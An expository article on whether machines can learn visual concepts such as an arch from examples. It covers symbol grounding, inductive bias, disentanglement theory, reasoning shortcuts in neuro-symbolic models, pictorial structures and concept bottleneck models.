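# Learning visual concepts without a human-written template

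## What a visual concept is, and what learning one from scratch means

A visual concept is a category that people or machines can recognise in images, such as the digit 8, a water bird or an arch built from toy blocks. The arch is a simple case, consisting of two uprights that do not touch and a block that rests on both. It has been a test case in artificial intelligence since 1970, when Patrick Winston presented a program that learned it from examples, and Winston (2010), in *Learning*, still taught it to students at MIT. Researchers working on learning visual concepts from scratch study whether a machine can arrive at such a definition by looking at pictures, when nobody has told it to look for uprights, gaps or things that rest on other things.

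"Upright" is a feature, a property that one can measure on an image or on a single part of it, here perhaps by checking that a block is taller than it is wide. "Supports" and "touches" are relations, which hold or fail to hold between two or more parts. Inspecting the blocks one at a time isn't enough to tell whether they form an arch. If you slide the uprights together until they meet, every block keeps its shape and the top block still rests on both, but the arch is gone. If you stand the two uprights on top of the long block, the blocks and the gap are the same, but there is again no arch. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) uses both of these as counterexamples to explain what an arch is.

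A rule combines features and relations into a test that an image passes or fails. For the arch it can look like this:

$$\text{arch} \leftarrow \text{upright}(Y),\ \text{upright}(Z),\ \text{supports}(Y,X),\ \text{supports}(Z,X),\ \neg\,\text{touches}(Y,Z)$$

The arrow means "if", the commas mean "and", ¬ means "not", and the letters stand for any three blocks in the picture. A learner's vocabulary is the set of features and relations it may use in its rules. If that vocabulary has neither "touches" nor a substitute for it, the learner can never express this rule, no matter how many arches it sees.

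A template is a description of a concept that people fix before learning starts. If a programmer types in the rule above, the template is full, and the machine has nothing left to learn about what an arch is. A partial template has blanks. For instance, "three parts, two of which support the third, while the two supporters stand in some relation to each other" leaves one relation to fill in, and a few well-chosen examples could do that.

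### From symbols to pixels

The words in the rule do not appear in a photograph. A classifier, a system that takes an image and returns a category, receives a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. To apply the rule, it needs procedures that detect "upright" and "supports" in that grid. Linking the words to these procedures is called grounding. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares a system without grounding to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

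A definition can ground a new word if the words in it are already grounded. In Harnad's example, someone who can already pick out horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise the first zebra they meet. But the chain of definitions has to end in something other than another definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian by leg, torso, arm and head replaces one ungrounded word with four. *CAMUS* (2019) notes, about the perception software of self-driving cars, that a flawless procedure for determining from the pixels whether there are pedestrians, and where, would already be the recogniser that the engineers set out to build.

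A still image can't show that one block supports another. It shows at most that one lies directly above the other and touches it, and we infer that the lower block bears the weight. Any procedure for detecting "supports" in an image has to rely on a stand-in such as "directly above and touching", and will be wrong about a block that hangs from a thread and just touches the two below. This problem doesn't arise for the arches of Rabold and colleagues, because their program receives a list of facts instead of images. People wrote the list beforehand, stating which block supports which and which blocks meet.

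### What a neural network learns

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which work without a stated definition of the concept. A network passes the pixel values through layers of arithmetic, and numbers called weights determine what each layer computes. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write this computation as $\hat{y} = g(f(\mathbf{x}))$, where $f$ turns the image $\mathbf{x}$ into features and $g$ turns the features into a predicted category $\hat{y}$. *What is deep learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes how training sets the weights. They start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. For each labelled example, a loss function computes how far the network's output is from the right answer. The backpropagation algorithm then works out which way to adjust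 each weight to reduce the loss. After many small adjustments, typically over tens of passes through thousands of examples, the loss is low and the network classifies most of the images correctly.

Training produces a long list of numbers, thousands in a small network and tens of millions in a deep one, and nobody can read "two uprights that do not touch" off it. The effect of each weight depends on the values of the others, so examining them one at a time does not reveal the concept. The features that $f$ computes are useful for the task, but the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that they may not have an easily explained interpretation either.

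Harnad distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with one. His example is a thermostat, which can be described as obeying the rule "heat below 70 degrees, stop above 70", although the rule is nowhere inside the device. Neural networks are like the thermostat in this respect. A network that identifies every arch correctly behaves in accordance with the definition of an arch, but does not hold that definition as a statement whose parts one could take out, read and recombine. The networks of 1990 were tiny by present standards, and researchers have since recovered some readable features from large ones, but this takes extra work because training does not make those features explicit.

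### Three ways to get a recogniser

The oldest way to make a machine recognise something is for a person to write the definition. This works up to a point for handwritten digits. Deep Learning with Python mentions counting closed loops, which gives two for an 8, one for a 6 and none for a 7. But the rule fails when someone leaves the top of an 8 open. The programmer then has to add a rule for that case and check it against all the earlier rules, and do the same for each new exception.

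Alternatively, a machine can fit the examples without producing an explicit description of the concept, as a neural network does. People then don't have to invent features, and when there are many examples, the learned features often work better than those people design.

A machine can instead use examples to find a definition that nobody wrote beforehand, and state it in logic, code or English. The result would be something like the sentence about two uprights and a block. This is what learning a visual concept from scratch means, in the sense that matters for explanation.

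The Bongard problems are a well-known test of that ability. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published these hundred puzzles in 1967 as a challenge for vision systems. Each shows six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what separates the two sides, such as outlined figures on one and solid figures on the other. Two attempts at solving them show how widely the meaning of "from scratch" can vary.

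*Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) used a visual vocabulary chosen by people and a grammar they wrote for combining its words into longer descriptions. The program searched the sentences this grammar allows for those that best described a given problem. It found the rule, but only by combining words its designers had supplied.

The system in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) has no fixed vocabulary, and the paper describes it as solving the problems from scratch. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, looks at a problem's twelve drawings and proposes twelve rules in English. The system then scores the rules it can by having the model write short Python programs for each one and running them on the drawings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, it solved 51 of 99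 problems. The average person solves about 47, and the five best human solvers averaged about 63.

That is a good result, but the system had a fair amount of help. The drawings were already sorted into two sides. Each request for candidate rules included the solutions to three other problems, and the code-writing step could use stored programs for 59 Bongard problems. The model had also learned English, including a great many ways to describe shapes, from text that people wrote.

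The model may even have seen the answers, which have been in print for decades. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides of each problem, and accuracy barely changed (0.835 before, 0.838 after). But in that check they gave the model the correct rule, and it only had to apply the rule to new drawings. The result is therefore little help in telling whether the model worked out or remembered the rules it had to produce itself.

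### What people may supply

"From scratch" is therefore a matter of degree, and the way to pin the degree down is to ask what people handed over. There are six candidates:

1. labels, which say which pictures show an arch and which do not;
2. the division of the image into parts, so that the learner starts from three blocks and not from a million pixels;
3. features, such as upright or wedge-shaped;
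4. relations, such as supports or touches;
5. the form of the rule, for instance a list of conditions that must all hold, or a Python function that returns yes or no;
6. names, both for the concept and for any features and relations that the machine comes up with.

Kinds of human input differ a good deal in how much they tell the machine about the concept. A person can sort pictures into arches and others in about a second each, without having to explain what makes something an arch. Telling the machine that whether the parts touch matters gives it a large part of the answer.

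In inductive logic programming, the field from which Rabold and colleagues take their arch rule, a learner typically receives all six and only has to pick the right conditions and combine them. People gave the 2018 Bongard program at least the labels, the vocabulary and the form of the rule. It is harder to say how much people gave the system of Langenfeld and colleagues. Nobody listed features or relations for it, but it got them from a model trained on human descriptions, and one can argue either way about whether that means people supplied them.

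A neural network trained on labelled photographs is given the labels and, in a weak sense, a form, since somebody chose the number and kind of its layers. Some networks need no labels and learn by reconstructing a sharp image from a noisy one. These networks are given the least, which makes them the most independent learners, but they return no definition of what they learn. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in building a learner that is this independent and also returns a definition.

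It is easy to overlook that the relations a machine learns don't come with names. A machine might learn that two of the parts must not touch, but store "touches" only as relation 17. The rule would be correct, but a reader couldn't understand it until somebody looked at examples of relation 17 and named it.

Every method relies on something that people specified in advance. According to Deep Learning with Python, learning algorithms are not usually creative; they search a predefined space of possible operations. A claim to have learned a concept from scratch is therefore informative only when accompanied by a description of that space.

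### Why a stated definition is worth having

People can check and correct a stated definition by reading it, but they can only test a fitted classifier. The arch rule in Rabold and colleagues is narrower than the one above because it requires a wedge on top and bricks underneath. Anyone who reads it can see that it will reject an arch with a flat roof, and can remove the wedge requirement. If a network had the same flaw, people would find it only by testing the network on arches with flat roofs. Fixing it would take more training pictures and another round of tests, and the next gap might be no easier to find.

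Formal verification, the strictest kind of checking, proves mathematically that a system meets its requirements, so those requirements must be stated precisely. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask how to state them for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and they think this may be impossible for some tasks. They instead specify the behaviour of the whole car, which must keep a minimum distance from any object, whatever it is. This seems right for cars, where treating everything with caution has few drawbacks. It helps less when the classification is itself the product, as with a classifier that reads medical scans.

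A stated definition is also only as readable as the terms it uses. If a rule relies on a neural network to detect "upright", a person can read the rule but not how the network detects it. Concept bottleneck models, which score a list of named concepts and decide from those scores alone, have the same limitation.

The definition must also be the one that the machine uses. Langenfeld and colleagues point out that a vision-language model's stated rule may be to separate spirals from other shapes when it is actually sorting by something else entirely. They prefer code because the program that sorts the drawings is itself the rule. But when no program gets at least 90% of the training drawings right, their system falls back on the model's judgement in words.

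When the code does make the decision, a reader can learn a lot from it. For example, one Bongard problem separates elongated shapes from compact ones. A program can do this by measuring how close each shape is to a circle and comparing the result with a threshold that an automatic search sets. But a star with deep notches is compact without being close to a circle, so someone who has read the program can predict that it may misclassify such a star without testing one.

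## Why examples alone do not fix a concept

A definition of the arch is useful only if it also classifies drawings that the learner has not seen, and examples alone don't determine which of those are arches. For example, a learner might record three yes-or-no features of drawings that show two uprights with a block on top: whether the top block is a wedge, whether the uprights touch and whether the blocks are red. These features allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 descriptions. A concept labels each description as an arch or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts.

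Suppose that a person labels five of the eight:

| Top block is a wedge | Uprights touch | Blocks are red | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | arch |
| no | no | no | arch |
| yes | no | no | arch |
| yes | yes | no | not an arch |
| no | yes | yes | not an arch |
| no | no | yes | ? |
| no | yes | no | ? |
| yes | yes | yes | ? |

The concepts that fit these labels differ only in how they fill the three gaps, so there are 2³ = 8 of them. The intended concept, "the uprights do not touch", is one of the eight. But four of the eight include the red, flat-topped arch in the sixth row and the other four exclude it, and the same is true of the other two gaps.

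Each new label halves the number of concepts that fit the examples, but for any unlabeled description, half of the remaining concepts still include it and half exclude it. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 descriptions, and the number of possible concepts has 309 digits. Even a learner that knew the correct labels for 1,023 descriptions would have no basis for guessing the last one.

Tom Mitchell concluded in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner that asks only whether a rule fits the examples can do no more than look up the cases it has stored. To classify new cases, it needs an inductive bias, which is some basis for preferring one rule to another when both fit the examples.

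With a suitable bias, a few examples can fix a concept. Suppose the learner considers only rules that list conditions which must all hold. Such a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of the three features, which gives 3³ = 27 rules, plus one that nothing satisfies. The first, second and fourth rows of the table are then enough to identify the rule. The first two are both arches but differ in shape and colour, so the rule must ignore shape and colour. The fourth is not an arch, so the rule can't be empty, and only "the uprights do not touch" is left.

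The gain comes entirely from the restriction, which may be wrong. If people used "arch" for structures that are either red or topped by a wedge but not both, no list of conditions would capture the word. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, call it a fundamental difficulty that a language for concepts that is fixed in advance may be unable to describe a new concept, so the concept cannot be learned.

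Anyone would take some of the 256 concepts more seriously than others. Mitchell's point is that this preference is a bias. It is usually a sensible one, but the learner did not get it from the five labels.

### Resemblance and simplicity

Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that if every property counts equally, we cannot label a new drawing by finding the labelled drawing it has most in common with. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, derives it by counting predicates, which are anything one can truly or falsely say of an object.

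If toy blocks come in four kinds (red wedges, red bricks, blue wedges and blue bricks), and predicates that apply to the same kinds count as one, then each predicate corresponds to a subset of the four kinds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates. A predicate shared by a red wedge and a red brick must apply to both kinds and may or may not apply to each of the other two. There are four such predicates: "red", "red or a wedge", "red or a brick" and one that is true of every block. A red wedge and a blue brick seem to have nothing in common, but they also share four: "red or a brick", "blue or a wedge", "red if a wedge, blue if a brick" and the one that is true of every block. With *k* kinds of object, any two kinds share 2^(*k*−2) of the 2^*k* predicates.

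It is hard to rule out "red if a wedge, blue if a brick" on the grounds that it is not a real property. Blumson examines several attempts to admit only real properties and finds that many fail. The philosopher David Armstrong, for instance, accepted properties formed with "and" (as long as something has them) but not with "or". Yet "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square". Blumson shows that Armstrong's conditions, taken together, leave each object with at most one property, so no two different objects resemble each other.

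Blumson prefers to keep all the predicates and give them different weights. This restores the ordinary judgement that a red wedge is more like a red brick than like a blue one, if "red" has enough weight. But logic only loosely limits the weights. It doesn't determine whether colour matters more than shape, and a learner that compares images needs that settled before it starts.

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains a riddle that raises the same problem for prediction. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The examples fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. A more ordinary version of the problem occurs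 in trained classifiers whenever a shortcut, such as the water behind a water bird, accompanies the label in every training picture.

"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman argued that it needs the date only if we start with "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need the date to define "green". Goodman thought we should rely on the predicates that people have used in successful predictions. This is reasonable advice, but it is a bias that comes from the history of a language.

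The common advice to take the simplest rule that fits may not settle which rule a learner should choose, because simplicity can depend on the words available. Suppose that, among the toy blocks, the red wedge is labelled "yes" and the blue wedge "no". The rule "red" fits, and so does "matched", if we use that word for red wedges and blue bricks. Each rule is a single word, but "red" includes the red brick and "matched" excludes it.

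If the learner's basic words are "red" and "wedge", the rule "red" takes one word, and the other rule becomes "red exactly when it is a wedge". If the basic words are "matched" and "wedge", the second rule takes one word, "matched", and "red" becomes "matched exactly when it is a wedge". Either vocabulary can express all 16 concepts. A learner who chooses the simplest rule will therefore give opposite answers about the red brick, depending on which words it started with.

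The mathematical theory of simplicity has the same dependence built in. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) sets Watanabe's theorem beside a formula by Ray Solomonoff, which gives every string of symbols $x$ (a list of labels, for example) the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ that make the computer $U$ print $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate the sum. But the lengths depend on $U$, because a computer with a different built-in language can print $x$ with a short program where $U$ needs a long one.

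Defenders of simplicity have a good answer to this when there is plenty of data. Moving from one general-purpose computer to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, a fixed amount that stops mattering with enough data. But a person can learn what an arch is from a handful of drawings. At that stage, the candidate rules may differ in length by only a few bits, far less than the likely length of the translator.

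For colours, what a camera measures seems to determine which terms are basic, since it measures red directly and never measures "matched". This doesn't help with "wedge" or "supports", which both require long calculations over thousands of pixels. If rules are written in terms of pixels, the shortest one that separates a few arches from a few other structures might well be about the average brightness of the picture. A preference for simple rules is useful once a learner has a good vocabulary, but it doesn't provide that vocabulary.

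### Recovering the factors behind an image

Seeing many images does not guarantee that a machine will learn the right vocabulary for describing them. Pictures of blocks vary in a limited number of respects, such as size, position and colour, which researchers call factors of variation. They call a machine's description of an image disentangled if each number in it follows a single factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee such a description from unlabelled images alone unless it has a bias that suits those images.

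Their theorem covers any two or more factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ that vary continuously and independently of each other. For any such factors there are infinitely many one-to-one recodings $f$ such that the new numbers $f(z)$ have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In words, changing any one of the true factors changes every one of the new numbers.

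The idea of the proof is a rotation. Let the pictures vary in size and brightness, measure both from their averages, and suppose that both follow the same bell curve. If you plot each picture as a dot, with size on one axis and brightness on the other, you get a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The cloud looks just as it did, but the axes now stand for

$$\frac{\text{size}+\text{brightness}}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\text{size}-\text{brightness}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

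These two numbers are independent and follow the same bell curve as before. If they were picked first and size and brightness were calculated from them, the same pictures would appear just as often. For factors that don't follow a bell curve, the proof stretches each one until it does, rotates the result and then undoes the stretching.

A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which of these worlds it is in, so its description must be entangled in at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even an infinite number of pictures would not help. "Size plus brightness" is like "matched" in the blocks example. It is as good as "size" by every test the data allow, and we find it odd only because we already have the other vocabulary.

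The theorem leaves open whether existing methods have a bias that suits real images. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of mostly simple, artificial pictures. The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors, and the method and its main setting together accounted for 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, which determines, for example, a network's starting weights. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. The setting that scored best on one set of pictures by one measure did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time when both the pictures and the measure were changed. These models were small and are now dated, so we can infer little from these figures about current ones, but the theorem applies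 to models of any size.

Extra information can break the symmetry. If a learner sees the same block under a bright lamp and then under a dim one, only one of the true factors changes, because the block's size stays the same, but both of the rotated numbers change. A learner that prefers descriptions in which fewer numbers change can therefore reject the rotated one. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, a learner can separate the true factors if it knows how many of them differ between the images in each pair, even if it doesn't know which ones.

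Interventions, such as experiments that hold one factor at a fixed value, can also help identify the factors behind images. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), Ahuja and colleagues proved that images from such experiments reveal the factors up to their order and scale, if the process that turns factors into images has a suitable mathematical form. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved a related result in 2016 for signals whose statistics change over time.

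All of these results replace one bias with another that is easier to justify. Some require a person to pair the images or run experiments, while others assume that neighbouring video frames differ in few respects. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few of many features are active at once. The resulting factors are still numbered and have no names.

### A known rule does not fix the features

The task should be easier if people supply the rule and the learner only has to find the features. Neuro-symbolic systems often work this way. A neural network reads symbols from an image, and fixed logic or arithmetic computes the answer from them. Training usually checks only the answer, because labelling every symbol is expensive.

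Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, give an example with handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The system sees two digits, reads each one separately and adds the results. During training it encounters only four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. The first two force it to read 0 and 1 correctly. The others leave three possibilities:

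| Image of 2 read as | Image of 3 read as | Image of 4 read as | Resulting sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2+3=5, 2+4=6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3+2=5, 3+3=6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4+1=5, 4+2=6 |

All three get every training sum right, and would do the same on a million more images of the same four sums. The mistake appears only with a new combination. Given a 3 and a 4, a system that has learned the second row reads them as 2 and 3 and answers 5.

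Marconato and colleagues call such misreadings reasoning shortcuts. Write $g$ for the true symbols in an image, $\alpha(g)$ for what the network reads and $\beta$ for the rule. A reasoning shortcut is then an $\alpha$ that gets at least one symbol wrong and still satisfies

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every combination $g$ in the training data. Networks do fall into them. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) used a similar task with the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, where the training sums amount to four equations with five unknowns, and some training methods very often settled on the same wrong solution.

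The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a driving system with the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But when it stops for a pedestrian, the system's explanation is a red light that isn't there. And if the same network is used in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

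The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols as well as the answers. This works, but excluding every shortcut may require labeling every combination of symbols, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Another version needs fewer labels: label a few examples of each symbol and have the network compare new images with those. In theory this works just as well, provided that the images of each symbol form a group clearly separate from the others.

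Well-chosen training data can also be enough. In one experiment, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds a single sum, 0+2=2. This fixes the reading of 2, and the readings of 3 and 4 follow. Asking for products as well as sums would also exclude both wrong readings, because the second row of the table turns 2×4=8 into 3×3=9 and the third turns 2×3=6 into 4×1=4.

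One can also make the network rebuild each image from the symbol it has read. Both wrong readings of the digits then fail, because each uses one symbol for two different digits. The reading in the second row of the table takes both 2 and 4 to be 3, and the one in the third row takes both 1 and 3 to be 1. However, a network that swaps pedestrians and red lights would pass this test, because it still uses a different symbol for each.

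The number of readings that fit the examples depends heavily on how the image is divided into parts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives a formula for the number of readings that get every sum of two digits from 0 to 9 right. If the network looks at both digits together, there are more than 10⁷⁸. If it has to read each digit separately and in the same way, only the correct reading is left, because doubles such as 7+7=14 determine every digit. For this reason *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) can use the full addition task as a benchmark without shortcuts. A person can decide in a moment that the network should read one digit at a time, without having to tell it what a 7 looks like.

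Street scenes don't divide up so neatly. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on driving data, including labels for the symbols, and none of the four removed all the shortcuts. The BEARS method has the more modest aim of showing which symbols may be unreliable. It trains several networks, typically five to ten, and pushes them to read the symbols differently while still getting the answers right. The system reports high confidence where the networks agree, as they would on 0 and 1 in the digit example, and low confidence where they disagree, so a person knows which symbols to distrust or label.

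Recent theory makes it possible to tell in advance when a task is safe. If only the correct reading fits the training combinations, and the system handles uncertain readings suitably, any network that predicts the answers perfectly has also learned the right symbols. Software can estimate how many wrong readings a task allows, and the overview describes a procedure by Takemura and colleagues (2026) that checks whether there are any.

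Networks are rarely perfect, and a small error rate on answers can occur with a larger one on symbols. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied systems that use the same network to read $k$ parts separately. If the rule gives a different answer for each symbol repeated $k$ times, as addition does for 0+0, 1+1 and so on, the error rate on symbols is at most proportional to the $k$-th root of the error rate on answers. With two digits, a system that gets 1% of sums wrong could still misread roughly 10% of digits.

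These guarantees assume that the learner knows the rule. A learner without a template must also find the rule, so it can go wrong in more ways. It could swap any two digits throughout and alter its addition table to match, and no sum would reveal the swap. At best, it sorts the images into the right groups, and someone else has to say which group contains the sevens.

### Choosing the bias

Any fixed bias can turn out to be wrong, so it would be useful if a learner could change its own. In 1982, Utgoff and Mitchell proposed a framework that automatically extends the language for concepts, drawing on several sources of knowledge to suggest plausible new terms. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, describe such methods as a search on two levels, in which the program searches for a good bias and the bias guides its search for a rule. But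 the counting argument also applies to the search for a bias, since many biases will be compatible with the same examples and the program needs some reason to prefer one.

A learner without a human-written template must therefore still have some bias. The practical questions are which bias it has and where that bias came from. It may come from a programmer who decides that the network should read one digit at a time, from the people who choose and pair the images, or from a model trained on human descriptions, as in the Bongard system of Langenfeld and colleagues.

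## Templates written by people

The most direct way to give a machine a bias is to write a description of the concept, or template, by hand. But a real picture never matches the template exactly. A block may lean a little, or a shadow may fall across it, so the program needs a way to measure how far the picture departs from the template.

Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager, who worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto, published such a method in 1973, now known as pictorial structures. They treated an object as a few rigid pieces joined by springs. A program tries the pieces in different places on the picture and adds up how badly each piece fits the pixels under it and how far each spring has to stretch. For parts 1 to $p$ at the positions $x_1, \dots, x_p$, the cost is

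$$G(x_1,\dots,x_p) = \sum_{i} l_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $l_i(x_i)$ is the mismatch of part $i$ at position $x_i$, and $g_{ij}$ is the penalty for stretching the spring between parts $i$ and $j$, which is zero if no spring connects them. The best placement is the one with the lowest total. The springs don't have to behave like real ones. For the arch, the penalty for the spring between the uprights can be zero at any reasonable gap and 10 when they touch.

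Suppose that a photograph shows an arch whose left upright is in shadow, with a well-lit block standing some way off. In another photograph, the uprights touch. The numbers below are invented:

| Placement | Left upright | Right upright | Top block | Springs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, shaded block as left upright | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| First picture, stray block as left upright | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
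| Second picture, best placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 |

On its own, the stray block looks more like an upright than the shaded block does, but using it would stretch the springs so far that the program chooses the shaded block instead. In the second picture every block fits well, but the total is still 13 because the uprights touch. With a cutoff of 8, the program accepts the first picture as an arch and rejects the second. People chose the cutoff, the parts, the springs and their stiffness, so this template is full.

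Even in a picture of only 50 × 30 points, each part has 1,500 possible positions, so a search over three parts covers 1,500³, or about 3.4 billion, placements. If springs connect each upright to the top block but not to the other upright, the program can choose the best left and right uprights separately for each position of the top block. That takes 1,500 × (1,500 + 1,500) = 4.5 million steps. However, without a spring between the uprights, the program can't check whether they touch, because the other two springs can only hold each upright near its own end of the top block.

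The method was little used for years, partly because of this computational difficulty, according to *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures*, which presents a faster search. Later versions learned from example pictures what the parts look like and how stiff the springs should be, so people supplied only part of the template.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model leaves more to training. People write a list of features, which this literature calls concepts, and the machine learns to detect them and to combine them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. The formula is still $\hat{y} = g(f(\mathbf{x}))$, as for an ordinary network, but each number that $f$ passes to $g$ now has a name, such as "black wings". (Koh and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.)

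Their best-known test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which people had annotated with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They kept 112 yes-or-no attributes. For each species, $g$ computed a weighted sum of the 112 attribute scores, so a person can read from the weights which attributes count towards classifying a bird as a crow. The model does not find relations between parts for itself. To describe an arch this way, somebody would have to add "the uprights touch" to the list as a single attribute.

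Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, $f$ learns to predict the attribute labels and $g$ learns to predict the species from the true labels, so $g$ never receives the scores of $f$ until both are finished. In sequential training, $f$ learns first and $g$ then learns from its scores, errors included. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

$$L_{\text{species}} + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{\text{concept } j}$$

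where each $L$ measures how wrong the predictions are. With a small $\lambda$, training rewards getting the species right much more than keeping each score true to its name.

| Training | Species wrong | Attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knee X-rays, where the models graded arthritis from ten features that radiologists use. One of these models, using a quarter of the data, did about as well as the ordinary network.

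The named features also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto backgrounds that matched their species during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background predicted it poorly.

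These results are now out of date. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six bottleneck models with an ordinary network, all built on the same older image network. On the birds, the bottleneck models identified 70% to 74% of species correctly and the ordinary network 73%, so the gap had nearly disappeared. On Pascal-Part, a set of photographs of everyday objects with labelled parts, the bottleneck models scored 52% to 83%, compared with 89% for the ordinary network.

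### Correcting a score

If a bottleneck model detects a bone spur that the radiologist recognizes as a flaw in the image, she can set the bone spur's score to zero and $g$ will recompute the grade. An ordinary network has no such score to correct. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted scores with the true labels. On the X-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten features reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

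Independent training gave the best results once all ten features were correct, since its $g$ had learned from true labels. But in a jointly trained model with a very small $\lambda$, replacing the scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse, because the scores had drifted from the features they were named for and $g$ had learned to use those scores.

People make mistakes when they correct a model. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied the effect of such mistakes using artificial pictures of robots whose type depends on known body parts. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck model with the right seven concepts scored 84.5% on its own and 92% after perfect corrections. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, it scored 88.6% when the expert checked at most one uncertain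 concept per robot, and 86% when the expert checked them all. Such an expert adds more errors than they remove on concepts that the model already detects well.

People seem to notice where a correction is needed. In the user study *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants' odds of changing a concept were about five times as high when the model had detected concepts wrongly as when it had detected them correctly. But noticing an error is not enough on its own to improve the final decision.

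### Labels and missing concepts

Somebody has to label every concept in every training picture. The full bird dataset has 11,788 pictures and 312 attributes, which comes to about 3.7 million labels. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on bottleneck models and found that 72 used this dataset. Each of the ten most common datasets had at least one fault, such as wrong labels, missing labels or concepts that people disagree on.

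The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. This removes careless mistakes, but it also records black wings for a crow whose wings are out of sight.

An incomplete list of concepts is a worse problem than a noisy one, because nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list. In the robot experiment, the training pictures showed only six of the ten kinds of foot, so an annotator working from them would list only six. Even after perfect corrections, the standard bottleneck model correctly classified 77% of the robots with unlisted feet, compared with 92% of the others.

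Alshami and colleagues tested a more extreme case, PartImageNet, whose list has only 40 parts for 158 kinds of object. A classifier given the true yes-or-no label for every part identified only about 12% of the objects, because many kinds have the same parts.

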